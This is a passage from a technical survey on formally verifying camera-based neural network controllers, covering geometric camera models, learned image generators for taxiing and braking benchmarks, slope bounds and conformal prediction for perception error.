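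The probability applies to one measurement. Over 240 measurements with independent noise, the chance that at least one falls outside its box is about 13%. Widening the boxes to six standard deviations would reduce this to about 0.05% but make them harder to verify.

The boxes can also serve as a runtime check. If a new image lies in none of them, no permitted state could have produced it, and the error bound does not apply. Searching all 960,000 boxes for every frame would take too long, but the proved bound narrows the search. For example, if the network estimates an offset and angle of 0, a permitted image must come from an offset within 12.66 of 0 and an angle within 7.13 degrees of 0, so only the boxes for about 36,000 tiles need checking.

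An image can pass this check without coming from a permitted state, because the boxes contain extra images. The output then still lies within the verified range for the box, but the true offset could be anything. For the road scene, the check is more likely in practice to wrongly reject an image. It requires every pixel in the upper half to be perfectly black, so any photograph with a bright sky would fail.

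### The camera as part of the network

Tiler's boxes don't capture how pixel values depend on each other. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) preserves this dependence by writing the camera as a ReLU network and placing it in front of the network being verified. The combined network takes the vehicle's state as input, so an ordinary verifier can work with a few numbers instead of a range for every pixel.

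The example is an aircraft that lands by camera. The picture shows only the two long edges of the runway, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and each pixel is either on or off. A point $x$ metres to the side and $z$ metres ahead appears at a position proportional to $x/z$, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly because it can only compute functions made of linear pieces.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing the coordinates. They replace the aircraft's position and pitch with the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge, $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$. They add a fifth coordinate, $\zeta_5 = \zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3$, which they need for the next step. The runway edge is then a straight line between two known points, and a pixel should be on if the line crosses one of the pixel's four sides.

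Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The position of an end relative to a line is the sign of a weighted sum of the $\zeta$ coordinates, so the test only has to compare signs. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when

$$|a + b| = |a| + |b|,$$

and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in the earlier two-pixel network. The complete test takes 68 ReLU units for each pixel and each runway edge. The designers set all the weights by hand from the camera's dimensions. (If a distant runway edge fits inside a single pixel, it crosses none of the sides and the test misses it, although a real camera might not.)

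A 16 by 16 image needs 17,408 units per edge, far more than the 256 in the two layers of the network under test. The same construction would take about 4.9 million units per edge for the 360 by 200 pixel images of the taxiing system. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the number of pixels and the inability to represent noise as limitations of their method.

The network in this study turns images directly into pitch commands, so there is no estimate to compare with $h^*$. The study verifies the commands instead. It divides the $\zeta$ coordinates into 4,096 small cubes and builds a finite model of the flight in which the aircraft moves from cube to cube. It then increases the amount by which a command may differ from the one at the centre of its cube until the model is no longer provably safe. Finally, it proves that the network stays within the largest provably safe tolerance throughout each cube.

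Building and checking the finite model took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on the tolerance. The verifier then averaged 76 seconds per cube in the reported samples, so checking all 4,096 cubes one after another would take about 86 hours. The paper concludes that the network is safe, but the requirement was narrow. The aircraft flew straight towards the runway at a constant 25 m/s and only had to avoid one unsafe combination of position and pitch. The model covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of flight.

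For a network that estimates distance, the verifier would still have to bound a division after the change of coordinates. The division would be in $h^*$ instead of the camera, because the true distance is a simple number in the original coordinates but a ratio in the new ones.

An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018), keeps the sensor formula simple in a different way. It divides the surroundings of a robot with a lidar into regions within which a linear formula describes the measurements. One solver picks a candidate set of active ReLU units, and another checks whether that set is compatible with the network's weights, the robot's motion and the lidar formula.

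### Positions with identical images

A digital camera has a finite number of pixels and colours, so a small enough movement may not change the image. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this fact in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Their method relies on image-invariant regions, which are sets of positions from which the camera records exactly the same image. The network gives the same output throughout such a region, so it only has to be run once there, and no bounds on its output have to be computed, however large the network is.

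Their scenes consist of coloured triangles. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixels the corners of the triangles fall into. Let $\lambda$ be the focal length and $w$ the width of a pixel. If a corner lies at a sideways position $x_0$, the camera is at $x$, and the distance between them along the camera's axis is $D$, the corner falls into pixel column $a$ when

$$a \le \frac{\lambda\,(x_0 - x)}{w\,D} < a + 1.$$

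Multiplying by $wD$ turns this into two linear inequalities in the camera's position. Each corner adds similar inequalities for its column and row, and further conditions cover triangles that are only partly in view. The positions that satisfy all these conditions form an image-invariant region.

To check a flight, the program divides the starting positions into such regions. It runs the network once per region, moves the whole region by the resulting command, and tests whether the path touches a triangle. It then divides the new region the same way and continues until every part has reached the target. Habeeb and colleagues assume the vehicle moves forward by at least a fixed amount at each step, so the search always ends. Unlike the cell method for taxiing, this method is complete as well as sound for its model.

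The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. One example camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a focal length of 35 mm. With a single corner 10 metres away, each region is about 3.7 mm wide and 4.9 mm high, so about 54,000 regions cover one square metre of camera positions. With a hundred corners at that distance, each corner would add dividing lines, and the same square metre could contain more than 500 million regions.

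Habeeb and colleagues reduce the number of regions by grouping those that lead to the same command and moving each group as one larger shape. This shape may include positions that the vehicle cannot reach, so if it hits an obstacle, the program traces the collision back to the start to check whether it is real. They tested the tool, AirVerif, on a simulated drone that follows a road. They report that the basic method works in scenes with around 100 triangles and that grouping helps in more complex ones. However, the camera always points in the same direction, and the drone is modeled as a single point whose velocity equals the command.

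### Interval images and rendered scenes

Image-invariant regions are of little use with a noisy camera, because two photographs from the same position differ. Interval images, another approach by Habeeb, Prabhakar and colleagues, give each pixel a range of colours, as Tiler's boxes do. One interval image can cover many invariant regions, but bounding the network's output again requires a verifier.

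Separate brightness ranges for each pixel are easy to compute but don't capture how pixels change together. Suppose the camera moves sideways by $m$, between −0.1 and 0.1, and two pixels on opposite edges of a line have brightness $0.5 + m$ and $0.5 - m$. Their sum is always 1, but each pixel's range is 0.4 to 0.6, so the ranges allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2. A more precise method gives each pixel lower and upper limits that are linear functions of the camera's position. A verifier based on linear relaxation can carry these functions through the network, and in this example $m$ cancels out of the sum.

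In a scene with several objects, one can hide another. A pixel well inside the front object's outline has simple limits, but a pixel near the outline may show either object, depending on the camera's position, so its limits have to allow for both. The limits are loosest at the edges of objects, which a network needs to estimate distance.

Similar calculations are possible for scenes that look like photographs. Gaussian splatting represents a real place as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, fitted to photographs of it. To draw a pixel, the renderer blends the blobs along the line of sight, starting with the nearest. If blob $i$ has colour $k_i$ and opacity $\alpha_i$, the result is

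$$\sum_i k_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j).$$

This is an explicit formula, so a program can bound it over a range of camera positions. The bounds easily become loose, because each opacity appears in many terms. Suppose a white blob (brightness 1) with an opacity $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6 lies in front of a solid grey one (brightness 0.5). The pixel's brightness is $\alpha + 0.5(1 - \alpha)$, which lies between 0.75 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $\alpha$ as independent and gives 0.7 to 0.85, a range three times as wide. Keeping the bounds tight takes much more care with thousands of blobs whose order can change as the camera moves.

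A sound bound on the renderer supports proofs about images of the reconstructed scene, but it doesn't establish that the reconstruction matches the real place or covers weather and light absent from the photographs.

### Estimators derived from the geometry

A pose estimator computes the camera's position and orientation. It is correct by construction when an engineer derives it from the camera formula with an error bound known from the start, instead of training a network and then bounding its error.

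The inequality for pixel columns shows the principle. Solved for the camera's position, it gives

$$x_0 - \frac{(a+1)\,w\,D}{\lambda} < x \le x_0 - \frac{a\,w\,D}{\lambda}.$$

If the position $x_0$ of a corner and its distance $D$ are known, the column $a$ in which it appears limits the camera's position to an interval of width $wD/\lambda$. An estimator that returns the middle of the interval can be wrong by at most half that width. For the high-resolution camera above, this is about 1.9 mm at 10 metres and 19 mm at 100 metres.

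Two known points also give the distance. Suppose the two near corners of a runway are 40 metres apart and appear 107 columns apart in an image from the same camera, which looks straight along the runway. Each corner could be anywhere within its column, so the true separation in the image is between 106 and 108 pixel widths. The distance is therefore between 993 and 1,011 metres. If the camera's orientation is unknown, the estimator needs more points, but the reasoning is similar.

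These limits require no training data and no verifier, but something must find the corners in the image and identify them correctly. In real pictures, a learned keypoint detector usually does this, so the unproved part of the system is smaller but still there. If the detector's error is proved to be at most two pixels, for instance, the engineer can widen the column intervals by two pixels on each side, and the rest of the derivation still holds.

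### The cost of more dimensions and the limits of simple scenes

Each quantity that can change the image multiplies the number of tiles. The road scene has two such quantities. If the camera's height could also vary, and Tiler divided it into 100 steps, there would be 96 million tiles. At the same rate per tile, the calculation would take about two months on the 40 processors instead of 15 hours. A fourth quantity with 100 steps would extend it to about 17 years. A camera that can move and turn freely has six degrees of freedom, and changes in light or weather would add more quantities.

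Adaptive tiling reduces the number of tiles by using large ones where they are enough. The tiles also need to divide only the variables that affect the image. In the braking example, the car's speed doesn't change the image (apart from motion blur), so the tiles divide only the distance and the environment conditions.

The alternative is to leave a condition undivided and let each box cover the condition's full range. If the brightness of the road may vary by 20 steps, every road pixel in every tile gets a range of at least 20 steps. The number of tiles stays the same, but the boxes include images in which neighbouring patches of road have unrelated brightness, so the error bound grows. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well for problems with few state dimensions and a sensor that a formula describes precisely.

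Few real scenes meet this description. The road scene has no curves, shadows, worn paint or other vehicles. The runway is a pair of thin lines with no airport around it. None of the camera formulas includes lens distortion or automatic exposure. A formula could include any of these, but each addition brings more quantities to subdivide or wider boxes.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry still argue for geometric models. Engineers can design the network from data and use the geometric model only to verify it. They point out that camera models learned from data have only been tested on samples, so a proof that uses one relies on an untested assumption about all other images. A geometric model also relies on assumptions, but engineers can read and check each one.

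How well results from a simulated scene carry over to a real one has to be measured. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. These tests compared individual runs, but a proof about a simulated scene can fail to carry over in the same way.

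## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

If no formula describes the camera's images, a neural network can learn to take a state and generate an image like the one the camera would record there. The weights of this image generator are known, so a verifier can analyse it together with the perception network. Katz and colleagues used this method for aircraft taxiing in 2021, and later studies have applied it to emergency braking.

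### Joining the generator to the controller

The same state can produce many different images, so the generator needs a second input. The latents $\xi$ are a short list of numbers that pick one of the possible images. With $\hat c$ for the generator, one turn of the loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ g(p(\hat c(s_t, \xi_t)))), \qquad \xi_t \in \Xi,$$

where the box $\Xi$ gives each latent a permitted range. The latents stand in for the environment conditions $e$.

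The generator's output is the perception network's input, so the two form one larger network. For TinyTaxiNet, this network has four inputs (two state variables and two latents) instead of 128 pixels. In each cell of the state space, the verifier covers every latent value in the box. It can also track how pixels change together when the aircraft moves, which Tiler's boxes do not.

Katz and colleagues trained their generator as part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The training set consisted of 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The first generator had convolutional layers, which most verifiers could not handle, so they trained a plain ReLU network to reproduce its images. When they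 trained the plain network directly against the discriminator, it showed signs of producing too little variety. They proved that, for the images the ReLU network can generate, the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centreline within a few seconds.

### What a box of latents covers

GAN training draws the latents at random and rewards the generator for believable images, but it doesn't determine what each latent controls. Katz and colleagues meant their two latents to capture the aircraft's distance along the runway, which changes the visible part of the dashed centreline. But one latent might alter both the dashes and the brightness, and its effect might vary from state to state. A proof for all latents between −0.8 and 0.8 therefore isn't a proof for a particular stretch of runway or particular kinds of light.

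The size of the box is also hard to interpret. In the taxiing example, training drew each latent from −1 to 1, so the verified box contains 64% of the training range. The grayscale braking benchmark has four latents, and according to Akinwande and colleagues, each may vary only from −0.01 to 0.01. If training also drew these from −1 to 1, the box contains one part in 100 million of the training range, and the images for a given distance probably differ very little. A larger box would include more varied images but make the reachable sets grow faster.

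### Overestimates within and between steps

The first taxiing proofs used looser bounds than the generator required. For each cell, the method computed the range of steering commands and combined it with the range of headings, as if any heading could occur with any command. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline with a heading error $\theta$ between −1 and 1 degree, and the network's estimates are exact. The controller steers by $-0.44\,\theta$, which at 5 m/s changes the heading by about the same angle in one second. The new heading error is about $0.56\,\theta$, so it lies between −0.56 and 0.56 degrees. Treating heading and command as independent gives a range of −1.44 to 1.44 degrees, so the error seems able to grow when it actually shrinks.

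Cai and colleagues call this one-step error. They reduce it by adding the dynamics to the joined network, so that the verifier bounds the next state instead of the command. This can fail when the dynamics contain a tangent, because the bounds become infinite if the overestimated steering range reaches 90 degrees. For ReLU networks of moderate size, they can instead compute the network's exact output sets and approximate the dynamics by a linear formula plus an error term.

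The method also overestimates between steps, because it replaces each reachable set with all the grid cells it touches. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, a set smaller than three cells grows to nine cells in two steps. To reduce this error, they join several turns of the loop into one long network and return to the grid less often. In the taxiing example, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. In the colour version of the braking example, whose images contain 24 times as many numbers, the earlier method could not prove any state safe.

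### One image per state

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model (a network that learns to predict what a machine will observe) that has no latent variables and generates exactly one image for each state. Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables exist to produce variety, whereas verification requires the image that corresponds to the state.

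They train the generator to minimise two penalties. The first is the pixel difference between the generated image and the true one, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects in their scenes are dark. The second is the squared difference between the controller's commands for the two images, which preserves details that cover few pixels but influence the controller. Because the second penalty depends on the controller, a new controller may need a new generator.

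The tests used three simulated tasks: Mountain Car, swinging a pendulum upright, and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. In these tasks the simulator draws only one image per state, so a generator without latents has no variation to lose. Outdoors, it would lose much of the variation between images of the same state. If the training photographs showed a state in both sunshine and shade, the generator would tend towards the average of the two, which might not look like either.

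A later version of the paper reports reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than those with a GAN, for the same starting states and verifier. Some of this improvement comes from covering fewer images. The later version also reports that bounding the generator and controller networks caused, on average, 67% to 78% of the remaining overestimate, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

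### A latent for the height of the sun

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but give them a physical meaning. In their model of the colour braking scene, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded the altitude for every training image, so the generator could learn what the road looks like at a given distance and sun altitude. A proof for the whole box then covers every sun altitude in the model, but not rain, which has no latent.

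The generator first turns the state into a coarse picture and doubles its resolution three times. Near the end, the latents rescale and shift each layer $F$ of the picture:

$$F \;\mapsto\; (1 + \gamma(\xi))\,F + \beta(\xi),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of the latents plus a constant. The state thus determines where objects appear, and the latents determine how bright they are. This probably suits changes in brightness better than shadows that move across the road. The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

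Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on simulated images that they had not used to train their own models. In the table below, pixel error is the root-mean-square difference on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Example | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
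| Taxiing | Plain copy of a GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

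The setup of the braking comparison favours the world models. Their training images came from the same set of simulated drives as the test images, whereas the GANs' training data is unpublished and may show different surroundings. The colour world model also received the sun's true altitude for each test image, while the GANs' latents stayed at the middle of their range. The taxiing comparison is stricter because the plain copy was trained on the test images. The world models still did better there, but by a smaller margin.

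### Results on the braking benchmark

The braking benchmark divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A cell is verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image in the generator's box.

Akinwande and colleagues first simulate thousands of runs from each cell to find the falsified ones. For the other cells they compute forward reachable sets, and they split any cell that this leaves undecided. They also work backwards from a collision, computing an over-approximation of the states that could still lead to one. A cell is safe if its forward set at some intermediate step contains none of these states.

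Parts of the procedure come from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which describes a verifier for controllers that receive the exact state. The verifier applies branch and bound to the dynamics and the controller together.

| Generator | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
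| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. Cai and colleagues do not specify their hardware, so the hours are only roughly comparable. The newer procedure took less than 10 hours for the 2,669 cells that the older one had verified, and about 1,030 hours for the cells that the older one had left unresolved. Working backwards verified 3,774 cells, and ordinary forward analysis verified 2,208. Joining several steps into one network, the main idea of the earlier study, verified only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

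We can learn little about the perception network from the falsified cells. Even a car that brakes fully from the first moment hits the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states, and 34.6% of the cells are falsified. The network and controller therefore do almost as well as immediate full braking, at least on images that may hardly vary.

In the colour version, the procedure has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The last fifth of the grey cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours. If the colour cells follow the same pattern, the full grid will take about 3,600 hours. The colour GAN from the earlier study cannot yet be verified because the problem does not fit in the graphics processor's memory.

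Akinwande and colleagues compute the limits in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that their results are immune to rounding errors in the software, the weakness that Jia and Rinard exploited.

### The cost of attention layers

For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a convolutional one, because the original uses attention layers, for which verifiers still compute only loose bounds. Attention layers let each part of an image influence how the network treats every other part. They then compared three perception networks on the same colour world model, with about 10 GPU-hours of verification for each. Each run started with the same block of 100 undecided cells and continued to other blocks if it finished that one.

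| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Time per verified cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so the difference in the computation needed to verify them is mostly due to attention. Verifying the original network takes about twelve times as much computation per cell as verifying the convolutional one, but the original network's average error is less than half as large. A designer who wants a proof today may therefore have to choose the less accurate network. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how far from the obstacle the controller stops it. An extra 0.2 m of average error matters little if that distance is 5 m.

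### A simple sensor model with learned noise

A generator doesn't have to learn the whole scene. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, start from a simple model $c_0$ of the sensor under perfect conditions, which comes from geometry or a simulator. A second model $n$ learns how real conditions distort the measurement:

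$$\hat c(s, \xi) = n(c_0(s), \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is the strength of a particular distortion, such as blur, so its range has a clear meaning. When engineers move the machine to a new place, they can keep the simple model and replace only the noise model.

Waite and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Blur and contrast change gradually from one state to the next, and a small network learns them easily. They verified that Mountain Car reaches its goal for a range of contrast and blur levels, using images of 20 by 30 pixels. Even at this size, the blur proof had 2,057 parts, which took an average of 17 hours each.

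When a lidar beam hits a shiny surface, it may never return, and the sensor reports a gap where there is a wall. A neural network's output changes continuously, so a generator would also have to produce all the distances between the wall and the gap, which the sensor never reports. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which beams are lost at a given position, and they set those beams to the maximum range. If the verifier cannot determine the classifier's output, it has to check both cases.

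They tested this model on a real one-tenth-scale racing car, using 21 beams and recordings of 115 real drives. When reflections were not filtered out, simulated drives with the noise model ended safely more often than real ones for all four controllers.

| Controller | Safe in real drives | Safe in simulated drives with the noise model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 88% |
| Second | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 90% | 98% |
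| Fourth | 0% | 29% |

The model correctly ranks the fourth controller last, but it predicts that the car survives 29% of drives with that controller, when in reality it crashed every time. The figures come from the noise model that Waite and colleagues later used in their proof, which covers the second controller on a single right-hand turn, with an added network that filters out the reflections. There was too little data to hold any out for testing, so the noise model's accuracy on new recordings is unknown.

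### From the generator to the camera

A proof about the generator would hold for the camera if the generator could produce every image the camera can record, meaning that for every permitted $s$ and $e$, the box contains some $\xi$ with $\hat c(s,\xi) = c(s,e)$. Because the model allows a new $\xi$ at every step, every real run would then be a run of the model. No learned generator reproduces camera images this exactly.

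Verification would also cover real camera images if each one lay within a known distance of some generated image, because the verifier could allow that distance as a tolerance on every pixel. Katz and colleagues propose a way to measure such distances. For each training image, a verifier searches the generator's input box for the closest image the generator can produce in the same state. The resulting distribution of distances is useful for comparing generators but sets no limit for images outside the training set. The tolerance might also be too large to verify. The colour world model's typical pixel error is about 30 brightness steps out of 255, whereas tolerances in the robustness competition rarely exceed 8.

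Two images can differ in many pixels and still lead to the same estimate, so one can compare estimates instead. For any $\xi$ in the box,

$$|h(s,e) - h^*(s)| \;\le\; |h(s,e) - p(\hat c(s,\xi))| + |p(\hat c(s,\xi)) - h^*(s)|.$$

A verifier can bound the last term for the whole box. Bounding the middle term requires camera images with known states, and anyone who has those can also measure the error on the left directly. Using the generator therefore helps only if the middle term is much smaller than the total error, so the network has to make nearly the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones. Waite and colleagues measured how much the network's outputs differ between the two. In Mountain Car, the position estimates differed by at most 0.09, or 5% of the track, in 2,000 test runs. For the racing car, the difference in steering was small on average but sometimes covered the full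 range of 30 degrees. They leave it to future work to turn these samples into a bound that a proof could use.

In their original version, Geng and colleagues went further and compared whole runs. They ran the system from the same starting state with true images and with the generator, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs over 20 steps. They then used conformal prediction to turn these distances into a limit that holds for 95% of random starting states, and widened the final reachable set by that limit.

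For CartPole the limit was 0.093 radians, or 5.3 degrees. The pole has to end within 12 degrees of vertical, so the proof has to keep the modelled pole within 6.7 degrees. The share of successful cells that the method could prove fell from 85% to 13%. For the pendulum the share fell from 93% to 65%, and for Mountain Car, where small errors grow less, it fell only from 96% to 94%.

This is the most direct attempt to bridge the gap, but it has limits. The 95% coverage is marginal, so it holds on average over the starting states and not necessarily for each one. Geng and colleagues widened only the last reachable set, which can show that the system reaches a goal but not that it avoids collisions on the way. The "real" system was itself a simulator that draws one image per state. The later version of the paper omits the widening step and lists transfer to the real system as future work.

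Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Their generator imitates a simulator, so a guarantee for a road vehicle would also have to cover the difference between the simulator and a real camera.

### The case for proofs about a generator

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they argue that the method goes beyond simulation and testing. It covers every state in a cell and every sequence of latents, and it includes the feedback from the controller to the next image, which robustness proofs leave out. It also lets engineers compare two perception networks under identical conditions.

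Failures may carry over to reality better than proofs do. A falsified cell comes with a concrete run, which engineers can repeat in the full simulator or on a test track. Akinwande and colleagues cite a study of two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in a world model can also occur in the real system.

The grey braking result weakens the argument that proofs go beyond testing. Sampling found collisions in 3,464 of the 10,000 cells, and the verifier then proved the rest safe. Sampling alone would have classified every cell correctly with a small fraction of the computation. The proof removed the doubt about untested states and latents, which was small here, but did not reduce the doubt about the camera.

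Sampling should be less reliable when more quantities vary, but proofs also become harder. In the later version of their paper, Geng and colleagues tried to verify a braking task in which the distance, the speed and two properties of the brakes could all vary. Their best method left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds.

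## Estimating error bounds from labelled data

An engineer who can measure the true state can estimate the network's error without a model of the camera. For example, a test car can record the network's distance estimates alongside laser rangefinder readings. But the records cover only some states and conditions, so a bound for any other case needs an assumption. Slope bounds assume the error changes gradually from one state to the next, while conformal prediction assumes future cases come from the same source as the recorded ones.

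### Slope bounds

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye treat the image as a function of the state alone, which amounts to fixing the environment conditions. Let $\rho(s)$ be the error in state $s$, and let $s_d$ be a state from the training data. Their bound is

$$\rho(s) \le \rho(s_d) + S\,\|s - s_d\| \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|s - s_d\| \le r.$$

The slope constant $S$ limits how much the error can change per metre from the training state, and $r$ is the radius within which this limit is assumed to hold.

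Suppose the network is off by 0.2 m at a training state where the obstacle is 20 m away, and $S$ is 0.1. The error is then at most 0.3 m anywhere from 19 to 21 m. If the controller tolerates errors up to 0.3 m, this training state certifies that whole range, while a training state with an error above 0.3 m certifies no distances. Training states 2 m apart would certify the whole road if each had an error of at most 0.2 m.

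To estimate $S$, Dean and colleagues collect a second set of labelled images, densely spaced around each training state. For each new image they divide the change in error by the distance from the training state, and they take the largest result, $\hat S$. The true $S$ may be higher because the steepest change may occur between samples, so they add a margin:

$$S \le \hat S\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

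Here every state in the region is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample, $L$ limits how fast the error can change between any two states in the region, and the steepest slope occurs more than $\tau$ from the training state. With $\hat S = 0.08$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m, $\tau = 0.5$ m and $L = 0.2$, $S$ is at most 0.108. Samples five times as dense reduce this bound to 0.086.

The engineer has to assume values for $L$ and $\tau$, since samples give a lower bound on $L$ but no upper bound. Strictly, a digital camera has no finite $L$, because the estimate can jump at the edge of an image-invariant region. The jumps may be small enough to ignore, but samples cannot prove that either.

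The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables that affect the image, as does the number of tiles in Tiler, but it does not depend on the number of pixels. If $r$ is 40 times $\varepsilon$, each training state needs roughly 40 samples for one variable, 1,600 for two and 64,000 for three.

### From the slope to a control guarantee

A slope bound is useful only while the vehicle stays near the training states, and perception errors can push it away from them. Dean and colleagues handle this for linear systems with known dynamics. Let $E$ be the largest perception error during a run and $R$ the largest error on the training data. Let $D$ be the largest distance from the training states that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception. The gain $G$ measures the controller's sensitivity: perception errors of up to 1 m can move the vehicle by at most $G$ metres.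 Then

$$\text{distance from training states} \le D + G E, \qquad E \le R + S \times \text{distance from training states}.$$

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

$$E \le \frac{R + S D}{1 - S G}, \qquad \text{provided } SG < 1.$$

(The paper prints $D$ instead of $SD$ in the numerator, apparently by mistake.) The vehicle must also stay within the radius $r$, which requires

$$\frac{D + G R}{1 - S G} \le r.$$

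The designer adds this condition to the optimisation that computes the controller. The resulting guarantee involves no probabilities and holds for runs of any length, as long as outside disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

Suppose $R = 0.2$ m, $D = 0.5$ m, $G = 2$, $r = 2$ m and $S = 0.1$. Then the perception error never exceeds 0.31 m, and the vehicle stays within 1.13 m of the training states. If the true slope $S$ is 0.3, the same formulas give 0.88 m and 2.25 m. The vehicle could then leave the 2-metre radius, so the guarantee no longer holds. At a slope of 0.5, $SG$ equals 1 and the formulas give no limit, because each error can move the vehicle to a place where the next error is as large or larger.

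An underestimated slope can therefore make the system unstable as well as invalidate the proof. Dean and colleagues give an example in which a controller sets a simple vehicle's acceleration and the perception error is proportional to the vehicle's distance from its target. Once $SG$ reaches 1, a standard optimal controller no longer reliably brings the vehicle back to the target.

Their experiments used simulated images of a blurry white circle on a black background and of the view from a car's dashboard in CARLA. For the car, they tried a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a program that matches each new image to about 200 reference images with known positions. In all cases the error grew with the distance from the nearest training state, roughly as the slope bound assumes. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the gain condition stayed near the training data, while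 those designed without it drifted away until perception failed.

The image-matching program can violate the slope assumption when it matches the wrong features, but this caused no failures under the robust controller. However, the test was favourable because the car moved like a point with freely chosen acceleration and followed a single route, and the researchers had collected their images around that route.

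### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors change gradually. Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled images that the network did not see in training. She computes the error on each image and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With $n$ errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound $\hat\varepsilon$ is the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

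where the brackets mean rounding up. For a failure rate of 1%, $k = 1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so the bound is the 990th smallest error. At least 99 errors are needed for this failure rate, because with fewer the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee requires the 999 recorded cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that changing their order would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this. If $\rho_{\text{new}}$ is the error in the new case, then

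$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\rho_{\text{new}} \le \hat\varepsilon) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The proof is that the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list, and it is within the bound if it takes one of the first 990.

This is marginal coverage, an average over states and possible calibration sets. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) gives the distribution of coverage for a single calibration set. With 999 errors in the calibration set and a target failure rate of 1%, 90% of calibration sets give coverage between about 98.4% and 99.5%.

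### When the controller decides which states occur

Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images are neighbouring frames of a single video.

Even if each calibration image comes from a separate drive, the error bound may not hold once a controller uses the network, because the controller changes which states the car visits. Suppose an engineer records the images while a person drives along the middle of the lane, where the network is accurate. The automatic controller then reacts to the network's errors and drifts towards the edge, where the errors are larger. The 990th smallest error from the human drives is then too small to use as the bound. If the engineer recalibrates and gives the controller a larger margin, the car again visits different states, and the new bound may not hold for them.

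Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, encountered this problem with a simulated robot that stands in for the taxiing aircraft. Their network outputs a set of possible states, and a program called a shield blocks actions that would be unsafe in any of them. In their formal model, the calibration data come from a robot that acts at random without a shield, so the coverage guarantee does not carry over to the shielded robot. They propose simulating the shielded robot, recalibrating with the new data, and repeating. They leave open whether this procedure would establish the guarantee.

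Engineers can avoid the question by fixing the controller and the bound, then testing both on complete new runs. But this requires driving with an unconfirmed bound, so the tests need a simulator or a safety driver. A slope bound also avoids the question, because it holds in every state near the training data, however often the controller visits that state.

### Separate bounds for separate regions

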